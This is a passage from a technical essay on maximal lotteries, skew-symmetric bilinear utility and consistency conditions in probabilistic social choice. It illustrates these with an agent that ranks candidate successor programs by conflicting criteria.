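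An agent that ranks its successors by five equally weighted criteria is more like those five voters than like a table of unrelated random numbers. It would often not need to randomize, and when it did, it would usually draw from a handful of successors. But this depends on the criteria being about as independent as the simulated voters. Criteria designed to conflict with one another could produce many more cycles.

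### The same cycle with different scales

In the running example, c is three times as likely as a because the agent prefers a to b three times as strongly as it prefers b to c. Multiplying all the strengths by the same number doesn't change the lottery. Other rescalings change it, even if they preserve the direction of every preference and the order of the strengths.

| Scale | φ(a,b), φ(b,c), φ(c,a) | Maximal lottery over a, b, c |
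|---|---|---|
| Directions only | 1, 1, 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Stated strengths | 1, 1/3, 2/3 | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) |
| Cubes of the strengths | 1, 1/27, 8/27 | (1/36, 8/36, 27/36) |

The order of the preferences by strength is therefore not enough to determine the probabilities. It implies only that c is more likely than b, and b more likely than a. Rescaling the strengths without changing their order can give c any probability between 1/3 and 1.

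With more options, two scales can even pick sets of successors that have no member in common. Brandl and colleagues compare lotteries based on directions with lotteries based on margins, and credit Dutta and Laslier with the first example of this kind. A small one has six successors:

- The agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each with strength 1.
- It prefers d to e, e to f and f to d, each with strength 1.
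- It prefers d to a, e to b and f to c, each with strength 3.
- In the remaining six pairs, it prefers the successor from a, b and c to the one from d, e and f, with strength 1.

If only directions count, an equal chance of a, b and c is maximal, because each of d, e and f beats one of those three and loses to the other two. With the stated strengths, an equal chance of d, e and f is maximal. Against a, for instance, it averages (3 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. All the strengths are odd whole numbers on both scales, so each scale gives the agent exactly one maximal lottery, and the two lotteries share no options.

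Such cases seem to be very rare. Brandl and colleagues found only a handful among millions of simulated elections, and the two supports almost always coincided, largely because there was often a Condorcet winner. The probabilities differed more often. In one of their examples, 49 voters rank the options cab, 48 rank them abc and 3 rank them bca. Counting only the direction of each majority gives b a probability of 1/3, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer a to b. Using the margins gives b only 0.04 and c 0.94. An agent whose three criteria ranked the options in these ways, with weights of 49%, 48% and 3%, would face the same choice between directions and margins, and it would be odd for the agent to build b a third of the time.

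A theorem in the same paper gives a more general reason to use the margins. The paper's example has nine options and five voters, whose majority preferences are so symmetrical that any rule that uses only their directions and treats options alike must give each option a probability of 1/9. Yet every voter ranks each of g, h and i directly below one of d, e and f, though the pairs vary between voters. Moving all the probability of g, h and i to d, e and f would therefore give every voter a better lottery. Maximal lotteries based on the margins never allow this kind of improvement, but those based on any other scale sometimes do. If the voters are an agent's criteria, an agent that cubed its margins or ignored their size could pick a lottery that is worse than another by every criterion. This failure never occurred in the simulations, so it matters little in practice. It is still a good argument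 for the margins, but only for an agent whose strengths come from equally weighted criteria that do no more than rank the options.

### Robust lotteries

The weights of the criteria may be uncertain. Khalaf and colleagues raise the corresponding problem for rankings of language models, where the result depends on how many votes come from each group of users. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. All the margins within each group are 0.6. The maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 probabilities of about 49.5% each when English speakers are 49% of the population, but gives model 1 a probability of 1 when they are 51%.

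Their remedy is to start from a set of plausible tables of strengths instead of one. Write φ_M for the strengths in table M. A *robust lottery* is a lottery p that makes

min over plausible M of (min over q of φ_M(p,q))

as large as possible. In other words, it has the best score when both the table and the rival lottery are as unfavorable as they can be. If only one table is plausible, a robust lottery is an ordinary maximal lottery.

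The method smooths out the jump in the running example. Suppose the agent knows that φ(a,b) = 1 and φ(b,c) = 1/3, but knows only that φ(c,a) lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The robust lottery gives a and c a probability of 1/2 each. At worst, the agent prefers either a or c to this lottery with strength 0.005. If it had guessed that φ(c,a) was 0.01, it would have given a, b and c probabilities of roughly 0.248, 0.007 and 0.744. If the true value were −0.01, it would prefer a to that lottery with strength 0.015, three times the robust lottery's worst case.

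At least one robust lottery always exists. If an option beats or ties with every other option in every plausible table, choosing it with certainty is a robust lottery. It is the only one if the option also beats each of the others in at least one table. If one option does better than another against every opponent in every plausible table, the worse one gets no probability. The paper also bounds how far the lottery can fall short under the true weights when the agent estimates the weights of different groups from a sample. The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

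On the LMArena votes, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lottery that guarded against every possible mix of four language groups spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Guarding against larger shifts in the mix raised win rates for the worst-served groups and lowered them modestly for the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on the votes used to compute the lottery and on held-out votes also shrank, from roughly 6% to about 2%.

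The drawback is that the agent may object to a robust lottery whatever its true strengths turn out to be, because the worst-case score can be below zero. Suppose the agent that judges successors by speed, reliability and fidelity has no idea how to weight them. Its robust lottery gives a, b and c an equal chance. If only speed turned out to matter, the agent would prefer a to this lottery with strength 2/3, on a scale where a unanimous preference has strength 1. With the weights in the running example, it would reject the lottery, as it did before.

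Robust lotteries also lose a consistency property. If an ordinary lottery is maximal for two tables, it is maximal for any weighted average of them, so two groups that agree on a lottery can merge without changing it. Khalaf and colleagues give two sets of tables for which (0, 1/2, 1/2) is a robust lottery. When they average the sets, that lottery's worst-case score is at most −1/2, while (0, 1/3, 2/3) scores −1/3, so it is no longer robust. Two sub-agents could therefore favor the same lottery and have to abandon it once they pooled their uncertainty. Robust lotteries may also not be unique, and they depend on which tables the agent considers plausible, since a wider set can give a different lottery.

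### What the agent has to know

An agent that wants one definite distribution doesn't need to know every strength exactly. Brandt points out that strengths between two options with zero probability are irrelevant. Suppose there are a thousand possible successors and the maximal lottery draws from five. The agent has to find those five first, but then it needs exact strengths only for the 10 pairs among them. For the 4,975 pairs with one successor inside the support and one outside, it needs to know only that none of the outsiders beats the lottery, and rough values are often enough to show that. The other 494,515 pairs make no difference.

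For those 10 pairs, the agent must know the ratios between the strengths, because their order alone doesn't narrow the probabilities enough. If the strengths are margins between equally weighted criteria, the efficiency theorem supports using them as they are. Otherwise, the agent needs some other reason to think that one preference is three times as strong as another, rather than 27 times. It also needs a rule for choosing among maximal lotteries when there is more than one.

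The agent's choices between lotteries can reveal the ratios, but its choices between definite options cannot, because it picks a over b whether φ(a,b) is 1 or 1/27. With the stated strengths, the agent is indifferent between a and a lottery that gives b with probability 2/5 and c with probability 3/5. If only the directions of its preferences counted, it would be indifferent when b and c were equally likely, and if the strengths were cubed, it would be indifferent when the probabilities were 8/35 for b and 27/35 for c. An agent with definite preferences between such lotteries could therefore work out its own scale, provided that it compares lotteries by the sample-and-compare rule.

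## How preferences between options become preferences between lotteries

An agent can have a preference about every pair of successors and no view about lotteries. Suppose it prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, where d is a successor that would malfunction badly. This ranking doesn't determine whether it would rather have c for certain or an equal chance of a and d. The minimax argument requires the agent to be able to compare any two lotteries. The sample-and-compare rule makes these comparisons by averaging, but an agent that compares lotteries differently may have no maximal lottery.

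If only the directions of its preferences count, the rule makes this agent indifferent between c and the gamble, because its preference for a over c counts as much as its preference for c over d. If strengths also count, the agent can be more cautious. For example, if φ(a,c) = 1 and φ(c,d) = 10, it prefers c to the gamble with strength (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5.

### SSB utility

The economic theory behind the rule is *skew-symmetric bilinear utility*, or SSB utility, which Fishburn introduced in 1982. In this theory φ applies to pairs of lotteries from the start, and the agent prefers p to q when φ(p,q) is positive. Skew-symmetric means that φ(p,q) = −φ(q,p). Bilinear means that φ is linear in each lottery separately, so that for any probability λ,

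φ(λp + (1 − λ)r, q) = λφ(p,q) + (1 − λ)φ(r,q),

and likewise for the second lottery. The sample-and-compare formula follows. A lottery p is a mixture of definite options, so linearity in the first place turns φ(p,q) into the sum of p(x)φ(x,q), and linearity in the second place turns each φ(x,q) into the sum of q(y)φ(x,y). Anyone who accepts SSB utility for a finite set of options has therefore accepted the rule.

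Fishburn derived φ from axioms about preferences alone. One axiom, *continuity*, requires that if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r ties with q. An agent violates continuity if it would not accept any chance of d, however small, in exchange for a chance of something better than c. No finite φ(c,d) can describe such an agent.

*Convexity* requires that if the agent prefers p to each of two lotteries, it also prefers p to every mixture of them. Likewise, if it prefers each of the two to p, it must prefer every mixture to p, and if it is indifferent between p and each of them, it must be indifferent between p and every mixture.

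*Symmetry* applies when the agent prefers p to q, q to r and p to r, and is indifferent between q and an equal chance of p and r, which puts q midway between them. It requires that if a mixture with probability λ on p and 1 − λ on r ties with an equal chance of p and q, then the same mixture with p and r swapped ties with an equal chance of r and q. For any fixed q, continuity and convexity are enough to measure how far other lotteries lie above or below q. Symmetry makes the measurements for different choices of q consistent, so that a single φ can represent them all.

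None of these axioms requires transitivity. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p,q) = u(p) − u(q), where u(p) is the average of the options' values under p. This difference changes sign when p and q are swapped and is linear in each, so it is a valid SSB utility. Every agent that maximizes expected utility therefore compares lotteries by the sample-and-compare rule.

Expected utility also satisfies *independence*, which SSB utility does not require. According to independence, an agent that prefers p to q must also prefer a coin toss between p and some third lottery r to a coin toss between q and r. The agent in the running example violates this. It prefers b to c. Now mix each of them equally with a:

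φ(½b + ½a, ½c + ½a) = ¼ × (φ(b,c) + φ(b,a) + φ(a,c) + φ(a,a)) = ¼ × (1/3 − 1 − 2/3 + 0) = −1/3.

The preference has reversed because the rule draws from the two lotteries independently, so it includes cases where one yields b while the other yields a. If the same coin decided both lotteries, those cases would never occur, because either both would yield a or the agent would be comparing b with c.

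*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) calls independence controversial and cites experiments in which people systematically violate it. The Allais paradox is perhaps the most famous example. These experiments make SSB utility attractive as a description of how people choose, but they are weaker evidence about how an agent should choose, since the people in them may have been making mistakes.

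### Cycles between lotteries from a single ranking

The sample-and-compare rule can also produce a cycle where there was none. The fund manager who wants whichever portfolio is more likely to outperform the other is an example. More money is always better, so the manager's ranking of definite sums is transitive. Suppose φ is 1 whenever the first sum is larger and −1 whenever it is smaller. The manager's preferences among portfolios A, B and C then have these strengths:

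φ(A,B) = 1/3, φ(B,C) = 1/3, φ(C,A) = 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9.

Economists call this the *Steinhaus–Trybula paradox*. It happens here because the manager counts a win by $3 million the same as a win by $1 million. The paradox cannot happen when φ is a difference of values.

Such a cycle doesn't harm a manager who can take the largest sum for certain. But an agent choosing a successor can rarely be sure how well a program it writes will perform, so each program is a lottery over levels of performance. Even if the agent ranks those levels sensibly, its preferences among the programs could form a cycle.

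It can resolve that cycle like any other. For the portfolios, the three-option formula gives probabilities in the ratio 1/3 : 1/9 : 1/3, or 3/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 3/7 for C. Because φ is linear, it gives the same answer whether the manager treats the draw of a portfolio and the portfolio's own uncertainty separately or as a single lottery over sums of money. Some other methods of comparing lotteries do not have this property.

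### Existence without numbers

The economist Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that an agent can have an unbeaten lottery even if no φ describes its preferences. As Brandl and Brandt summarize the theorem, if preferences are continuous and convex, every nonempty, compact and convex set of lotteries contains an unbeaten one. Roughly, a set is compact if it has no missing edges. It is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The set of all lotteries over finitely many options meets these conditions.

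A short proof by contradiction starts by supposing that for every lottery p, the agent prefers some other lottery q to p. By continuity, it also prefers q to every lottery sufficiently close to p. We can then choose finitely many lotteries, q₁ to qₙ, such that for every p the agent prefers at least one of them to p. Let f(p) be a mixture of the qᵢ that the agent prefers to p, with weights that vary continuously with p. By convexity, the agent prefers f(p) to p. But f is a continuous function from the set of lotteries to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, f(p) = p for some p. The agent would then prefer p to itself, which is a contradiction.

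This argument uses only one part of convexity, that a mixture of improvements on p is an improvement on p. It therefore covers an agent that scores every lottery on speed, reliability and fidelity and judges it by its lowest expected score. The agent's preferences don't fit SSB utility, because it can be indifferent among a fast successor, a reliable one and a faithful one while preferring a mixture of the three to each of them. But the agent still has an unbeaten lottery. Sonnenschein's theorem is more general, but it gives no simple method of calculating the probabilities, whereas φ reduces the problem to a linear program.

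### A committee that votes on lotteries

Suppose the agent's preferences come from three sub-agents with equal votes, which rank the options abc, bca and cab. Each gives utility 1 to its first choice, 0.4 to its second and 0 to its third, and votes for whichever of two lotteries has the higher expected utility. Although each sub-agent is coherent, their votes between options produce a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

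Under the sample-and-compare rule an equal chance of a, b and c would be the maximal lottery, because the three margins are equal. The committee would vote it down. The table gives each sub-agent's expected utility:

| Lottery | Sub-agent abc | Sub-agent bca | Sub-agent cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of a, b and c | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| a with probability 2/3, c with 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
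| c for certain | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| b for certain | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

The second lottery beats the first with the votes of abc and cab. Then c beats the second lottery with the votes of bca and cab, and b beats c with the votes of abc and bca. Finally, the equal-chance lottery beats b with the votes of abc and cab, which completes the cycle.

Every other lottery would also have been beaten. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, gave the general argument for voters who maximize expected utility. If a majority prefers one option to another, the same majority prefers getting that option for certain to any lottery between the two, so the lottery loses to one of its own options. A lottery over three options can be treated as a lottery between one option and an inner lottery over the other two. Replacing the inner lottery with its majority winner improves the whole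 lottery for the same majority, so every three-option lottery loses to a two-option lottery, which in turn loses to a definite option. In a cycle each definite option also loses to another, so no option or lottery is unbeaten.

This descent would go the same way with any utility between 0 and 1 in place of 0.4. The exact value matters only for the last vote, in which the equal-chance lottery beats b. An option that is the first choice of a majority stops the descent, because no lottery can defeat it. Exact ties can also leave a lottery unbeaten, but Zeckhauser points out that there is then little reason to choose the lottery over one of the unbeaten options in it.

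Sonnenschein's theorem doesn't apply because the committee's preferences are not convex. Three lotteries each beat the equal-chance lottery by two votes to one: a with probability 2/3 and c with 1/3, b with 2/3 and a with 1/3, and c with 2/3 and b with 1/3. An equal mixture of these three is the equal-chance lottery. With convex preferences, the committee would have to prefer that lottery to itself.

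### What a cyclic agent has to give up

The same descent is available to an agent with no sub-agents if it accepts independence. Every lottery gives some option x positive probability, and in a cycle the agent prefers another option y to x. By independence, it prefers the lottery that moves x's probability to y, so no lottery is maximal. Any argument for independence is therefore also an argument against using maximal lotteries when the agent's options form a cycle.

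To illustrate the usual argument for independence, suppose the agent chooses its successor by spinning a wheel with three equal segments, marked a, b and c. Someone offers to repaint the b segment as a second a. If the wheel stops on the repainted segment, the agent gets a instead of b, which it prefers. If it stops anywhere else, the repainting makes no difference, so the change can only help. Yet an agent that uses the sample-and-compare rule, with all three preferences equally strong, is indifferent to the offer.

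But for an agent with cyclic preferences, the argument leads to a contradiction. If we repaint all three segments at once, b as a, c as b and a as c, every segment carries something the agent prefers to what was there before, yet the wheel still gives a, b and c an equal chance. An agent that cares only about the probabilities must be indifferent between the two wheels, while one that accepts every segment-by-segment improvement must prefer the new one. No cyclic agent can do both. The sample-and-compare rule and the committee both keep the principle that only probabilities matter, but the committee also accepts each repainting on its own, so it ends up back at the lottery it started with.

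Rejecting the single repainting is a real drawback, because an agent about to spin this wheel once has an obvious reason to want an a where there is now a b. Its only defense is that applying the same reason to every segment would lead it to exchange a lottery for an identical one. A defender of coherence would blame the cycle instead, but removing the cycle brings back the problem of which ranking to adopt.

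### When nearly everyone prefers a lottery

Even when there is no cycle, a large majority of a committee can prefer another lottery to the maximal one. In an example from Zeckhauser, the 101 Club must choose one entertainment for all its members. Fifty love football, fifty love ballet, and one loves musical comedy. The football fans dislike the musical almost as much as the ballet, and the ballet fans dislike it almost as much as the football. In pairwise votes the musical beats each of the others by 51 to 50, so it is a Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery selects it with certainty. A coin toss between football and ballet would beat the musical by 100 votes to 1.

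The disagreement is over how a football fan compares the musical with the coin toss. Under expected utility, the fan much prefers the coin toss, because it offers an even chance of football and the musical is hardly better than ballet. If only the direction of each preference counts, the fan is indifferent, because the coin toss is equally likely to give something better than the musical as something worse. The ballet fans are indifferent for the same reason, so the lone lover of musicals decides the result.

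Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, gives an example in which the vote would be unanimous. Three people must choose one of themselves as leader or have no leader. Each gets utility 1 from leading, 0 if someone else leads, and a small amount ε, less than 1/3, from anarchy. Anarchy beats each potential leader by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery selects anarchy for certain. But all three would prefer to pick a leader at random, which gives each of them an expected utility of 1/3. An agent could be in this position if each of its sub-agents wanted a successor built around its own goal and the only alternative was a compromise that served all of them badly.

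Garrabrant doesn't think maximal lotteries are at fault, because a rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish this situation from one in which anarchy gives everyone 1 − ε. The rankings would be the same, but anarchy would then be the right choice.

Whether the problem arises depends on the voters' attitudes to risk. Zeckhauser works out the condition for three people, one who prefers the left option, one who prefers the right, and one who prefers the middle. Suppose the first two people's utilities for the middle option are 70 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The first will accept a lottery between the extremes only if the left option has a chance above 70%, and the second only if that chance is below 40%, so no lottery can win both votes. If their utilities are 40 and 20, any lottery that gives the left option a chance between 40% and 80% wins both votes. No such lottery can beat the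 middle option if the two utilities add up to more than 100.

Adding up the sub-agents' utilities would avoid the musical, anarchy and all cycles, but it requires a common scale, which an agent with conflicting criteria may lack. Using expected utility for each sub-agent separately requires much less. The utility of 0.4 in the committee example just means that a sub-agent is indifferent between getting its second choice for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of its first choice and a 60% chance of its third.

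### Drawing a lottery at random

In 2022 Garrabrant proposed a way to use this extra information without comparing the voters' scales. A *lottery-lottery* is a random draw whose results are lotteries. The group compares two lottery-lotteries by drawing one lottery from each and having every voter choose between the two by expected utility. A lottery-lottery is maximal if, on average over the draws, it gets at least as many votes as any rival it is compared with. The group draws a lottery from the maximal lottery-lottery, then an option from that lottery.

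This amounts to treating every lottery as a candidate and then looking for a maximal lottery over the enlarged set. An option is sure to win only if it beats every lottery as well as every other option, and neither the musical nor anarchy does.

In the leadership example, a maximal lottery-lottery exists. It draws a lottery in which each person's chance of leading is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2/3. One way is to pick a random point on the outline of the triangle with corners (2/3, 1/3, 0), (0, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), and use its coordinates as the three chances. Suppose a rival lottery gives one of the three people expected utility u. That person votes for the rival with probability 3u/2, or with probability 1 if u is above 2/3. The three expected utilities add up to at most 1, so the rival gets at most 3/2 of the three votes on average, which is no more than half. Anarchy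 gets only 9ε/2 votes on average, which is less than 3/2 because ε is less than 1/3. Counting both the draw of the lottery and the draw of the leader from it, each person has a 1/3 chance of leading.

The minimax argument doesn't extend to lottery-lotteries in general, because there are infinitely many lotteries to draw from and the payoffs jump. Games with infinitely many choices still have solutions when the payoffs change smoothly, but here, as a lottery gets gradually worse for a voter, the vote stays the same until the two lotteries tie, and then it flips. Garrabrant conjectured that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists but couldn't prove it, and several attempts by others failed because of these jumps.

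The conjecture is false. A counterexample with three candidates, x, y and z, needs only 25 voters:

| Number of voters | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

AI found most of the disproof, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. The disproof uses five fixed challenges: z for certain (weight 57), an equal chance of x and z (weight 43), and very slightly shifted versions of z (weight 4), of an equal chance of x and z (weight 26), and of an equal chance of x and y (weight 6). Each shift breaks ties in a chosen direction. Against any single lottery, the challenges win more votes than they lose on a weighted average. A lottery-lottery is a mixture of single lotteries, so the challenges also win on average against it, and at least one of them must beat it.

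The weights add up to 136, and once the shifts are small enough to ignore, the weighted total of votes always favors the challengers by at least 1. So every lottery-lottery loses to some lottery by about 1/136 of a vote or more, which means that none can come arbitrarily close to being unbeaten.

Another kind of approximation always exists. If the draw may use only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of, say, 1/40, there are finitely many of them, so the minimax theorem applies again. Garrabrant computed one case with three voters and three candidates. The candidates' overall chances were 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323 with multiples of 1/30, and 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320 with multiples of 1/40. These numbers look stable, and a committee could use them. For the 25 voters, though, any solution on a grid loses to some lottery between the grid points, so the committee would have to agree to consider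 only lotteries on the grid.

### Whether the verdict is the agent's own

An agent that already has preferences between lotteries can check whether they satisfy continuity, convexity and symmetry. If they do, φ just summarizes them, and a maximal lottery is one to which the agent prefers no other. Choosing a maximal lottery then follows the agent's own preferences as fully as choosing the best option follows an expected-utility maximizer's. But if the agent prefers one lottery to another when most of its sub-agents do, using a maximal lottery would mean overriding its preferences. In the three-way example, it would have to accept an equal chance of a, b and c although it would rather have a with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3.

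An agent may have preferences only between definite successors, perhaps because it has never had to consider anything else. A rule that extends those preferences to lotteries then doesn't conflict with any preference the agent already has. But the claim that no lottery is preferred to the maximal lottery is true only under this added rule, which needs its own justification.

Repetition would be one justification for comparing two lotteries by the average strength of preference between their outcomes. If the agent made thousands of similar choices, this average would describe fairly well how the results of one lottery compared with those of the other. But an agent might choose its successor only once, and it will never see what the other lottery would have drawn.

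One can also defend the axioms directly. Convexity is plausible for a single agent, because if it prefers c to each of two successors, it is hard to see why it should prefer a coin toss between those two to c. The members of the 101 Club do have a good reason to prefer the coin toss, since it gives each large faction a chance of something it loves. So convexity is harder to defend for an agent made up of factions, and such agents are among the most likely to have cyclic preferences. Brandl and Brandt also defend continuity and convexity on the basis of consistent choice from different menus.

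When an agent's criteria only rank the options, a theorem by Brandl and Brandt also supports comparing lotteries by sampling. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a method of combining rankings into a transitive group preference must let one voter dictate the result if the group respects unanimous preferences and its preference between two options depends only on how the voters compare those two. Brandl and Brandt apply both conditions to lotteries and replace transitivity with continuity, convexity and symmetry. If the method must also treat voters equally and allow any ranking of the options, exactly one method remains. It adds up the pairwise margins and compares lotteries by sampling, so its unbeaten lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

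This is the best available reason for such an agent to adopt the rule, but it depends on what we assume each criterion prefers. The theorem requires every criterion to compare lotteries by which is more likely to produce the better option. A criterion that ranks four successors a, b, c, d from best to worst must therefore be indifferent between c and an equal chance of a and d, even if d is a disaster. Brandl and Brandt derive this requirement by showing that no other way of extending the rankings to lotteries is compatible with all their conditions. That is no evidence that a given criterion really is indifferent. They also show that if each voter must compare lotteries by expected utility, their conditions can hold together only if every voter sorts the options into at most two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The resulting method is approval voting.

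The agent also cannot choose between rules by checking whether each rule's result is acceptable under that rule. In the running example, one rule might use the stated strengths and another only the directions. Each lottery is acceptable under the rule that selects it but not under the other, and an agent with preferences only between a, b and c has no preference between the two lotteries.

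## Whether choosing by lottery is consistent from one menu to another

The calculations so far assume a fixed set of possible successors. But the agent may think of a new design, or find that an old one doesn't run. A *menu* is everything the agent can choose at one decision, whether definite options or lotteries. If its choices from different menus are inconsistent, what it becomes could depend on the order in which it happened to think of the designs.

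### Shrinking and merging menus

Economists use two conditions, which Amartya Sen studied in 1971, to test whether choices from different menus are consistent. *Contraction consistency* requires that if the agent would choose a lottery from a menu, it would still choose that lottery after the menu shrinks, as long as the smaller menu contains it. *Expansion consistency* requires that if the agent would choose the same lottery from each of two menus, it would also choose that lottery from the combined menu.

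An agent with a cycle cannot satisfy contraction if its menus contain only definite options. Suppose it picks c from a, b and c. If a is then removed, contraction requires it to pick c over b, although it prefers b. Picking b leads to the same conflict when c is removed, and so does picking a when b is removed.

The problem disappears when the menu includes lotteries. Suppose the earlier example also has a fourth successor d, which the agent prefers to a but not to b or c. The lottery p = (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) over a, b and c is maximal on this menu. If d drops out, p is still maximal, because removing d adds no options. For expansion, suppose p is also maximal on a menu of a, b, c and a fifth successor e. The combined menu has lotteries that neither menu had, such as a coin toss between d and e. But φ(p, coin toss) is the average of φ(p,d) and φ(p,e), and neither is negative, so the agent does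 not prefer the coin toss to p.

### Consistent choice without transitivity

Sen showed that an agent that may face any finite menu satisfies both conditions exactly when there is some pairwise preference such that the agent always chooses the options that nothing else on the menu beats. If there are finitely many options in all, that preference cannot contain a cycle, because a menu of just the options in the cycle would have no unbeaten option. Consistency therefore used to be an argument against cyclic preferences.

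Brandl and Brandt proved a counterpart for *convex* menus, which contain every mixture of their members. They assume that the agent's choices vary continuously with the menu, and that if the menu is two lotteries and all their mixtures, the agent either chooses one of the two or accepts anything on the menu. Such an agent satisfies contraction and expansion if and only if it always chooses the lotteries that are unbeaten under a continuous and convex preference, which need not be transitive.

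Half of the proof generalizes the argument about d and e, using convexity in place of averaging. The other half defines a preference from the agent's choices. The agent prefers p to q if it takes only p from the menu of p, q and their mixtures. Brandl and Brandt show that this preference is continuous and convex, and that it explains the agent's choices from every other convex menu.

The theorem's argument for convex preferences depends on the expansion condition, which is demanding when menus are convex. Suppose again that an agent judges a lottery by its lowest expected score on speed, reliability and fidelity. It can build a compromise successor that scores 0.1 on all three, or one of three specialists, each scoring 1 on a different criterion and 0 on the others. From a menu containing the compromise and the first two specialists, it chooses the compromise, since any mixture that includes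 a specialist scores less than 0.1 on fidelity. It also chooses the compromise when the only alternative is the third specialist. When the two menus are merged, it prefers an equal chance of the three specialists, which has an expected score of 1/3 on every criterion. This violates expansion, but it is hard to call it a mistake, because neither original menu contained the three-way lottery.

Maximal lotteries also violate a stronger condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. It requires that if the agent accepts two lotteries on one menu, it never accepts one and rejects the other on another menu that contains both. In the running example, the agent is indifferent between a and the maximal lottery p, so it accepts either when the menu contains only those two and their mixtures. But on the full menu it accepts p and rejects a, because it prefers c to a.

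The failure doesn't depend on having three criteria or unequal strengths. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, add up the preferences of two individuals who rank three options in opposite orders. One values them at 4, 2 and 0, and the other gives all three pairwise preferences a strength of 3. The sum is a cycle in which all three preferences are equally strong, and the axiom fails in the same way. An agent that satisfied both contraction and the stronger axiom would have transitive preferences, so a cyclic agent can't satisfy both.

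### When a new option helps a losing one

Contraction and expansion apply to whole lotteries, and they don't stop the probability of a single option from moving in a surprising direction. A rule is *regular* if adding an option to the menu never raises the probability of an option that was already there. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, show that maximal lotteries are not regular. In their example, two of three voters prefer the first candidate to the second, so the second has probability 0. Then a third candidate enters who beats the first and loses to the second. This creates a cycle in which the majorities are all the same size, and the second candidate's probability rises to 1/3.

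The same thing happens in the running example. When only a and b are available, the agent is certain to choose a. When c is also available, the agent chooses b with probability 1/3 and a with probability only 1/6.

This doesn't contradict contraction, which applies only if the chosen lottery is still available. The lottery (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) produces c half the time, so it is unavailable once c leaves the menu, and contraction doesn't determine what should replace it. A stricter reading of contraction would restrict the probability of each option separately. Brandl and colleagues note that Pattanaik and Peleg used a stronger reading in 1986 and obtained an impossibility result resembling Arrow's.

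Any rule that always picks the preferred option from a menu of two, as maximal lotteries do, violates regularity when preferences are cyclic. Suppose the agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Then b has probability 0 against a, c has probability 0 against b, and a has probability 0 against c. Under regularity, adding a third option can't raise these probabilities, so all three options would have probability 0 on the full menu, but the probabilities have to add up to 1. An agent with cyclic preferences must therefore either give up regularity or sometimes take the less preferred of two options.

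### Copies of the same successor

A software agent can make any number of versions of one successor by renaming a variable or reordering two lines. If the agent gave every program an equal chance, each added copy of a would raise the chance of choosing a or one of its copies. With a, b and c on the menu, that chance would be 1/3, and adding one copy of a would raise it to 1/2. Anyone able to add programs to the menu could then influence the agent's choice.

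Maximal lotteries prevent this. Suppose a′ is a copy of a, so the agent prefers a′ to b with strength 1, prefers c to a′ with strength 2/3, and is indifferent between a and a′. A lottery is now maximal if it gives b a probability of 1/3, gives c a probability of 1/2, and divides the remaining 1/6 between a and a′ in any way. A rule satisfies *cloning consistency* if adding copies of an option does not change the probabilities of the other options.

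*Composition consistency* also requires the agent to divide the copies' joint probability as it would if the copies were the whole menu. If the agent prefers a to a′, however slightly, a gets all of the 1/6. If three versions of a formed an equal-strength cycle, each would get 1/18.

Most variants would not be exact copies, because they would differ a little in how they compare with b and c. Their total probability would still be close to 1/6. As the differences shrink, maximal lotteries can only approach lotteries that are maximal when the variants are exact copies, and all of those give a and its copies 1/6 in total. The probability could still shift abruptly from one variant to another.

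In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl and colleagues proved that only one rule for turning voters' rankings into lotteries satisfies composition consistency, *population consistency* and some mild requirements such as continuity. That rule returns the maximal lotteries based on majority margins. Population consistency, which robust lotteries lack, means that if two groups of voters choose the same lottery, they still choose it after they merge. No rule that names a set of winners without assigning probabilities satisfies both consistency conditions. Using the cubes of the margins satisfies composition consistency but not population consistency. Drawing a voter at random and taking that voter's favorite satisfies population consistency. It also keeps the probabilities of the other options fixed when copies of an option are added, but it can violate composition consistency by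 dividing the copies' share wrongly.

In June 2026 Brandl and Brandt revisited this theorem. The original version describes an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking, so it treats 12 voters the same as 1,200 divided in the same way. The new version starts from a finite number of individual voters, assumes only a weaker form of continuity, and allows irrational probabilities. It also requires an infinite stock of conceivable options. With any finite stock of five or more, other rules satisfy both conditions and sometimes return lotteries that are not maximal, though every lottery they return is approximately maximal.

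An agent with a fixed amount of memory can build only finitely many programs, so the new theorem doesn't strictly apply to a rule that covers just those programs. The original theorem may suit an agent better, because the weights of the agent's criteria are fractions rather than numbers of voters. Nobody yet knows whether finitely many options would be enough for the original theorem.

### One modification at a time

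On a menu of two options that don't tie, the one the agent prefers is a Condorcet winner, so the agent chooses it with certainty, even if mixtures of the two are also available. Brandl and colleagues show that composition consistency and population consistency imply this, so a rule that used a lottery on such menus would violate one of them. Drawing a criterion at random is such a rule, and in the running example the agent using it would replace c with b only 7 times in 12.

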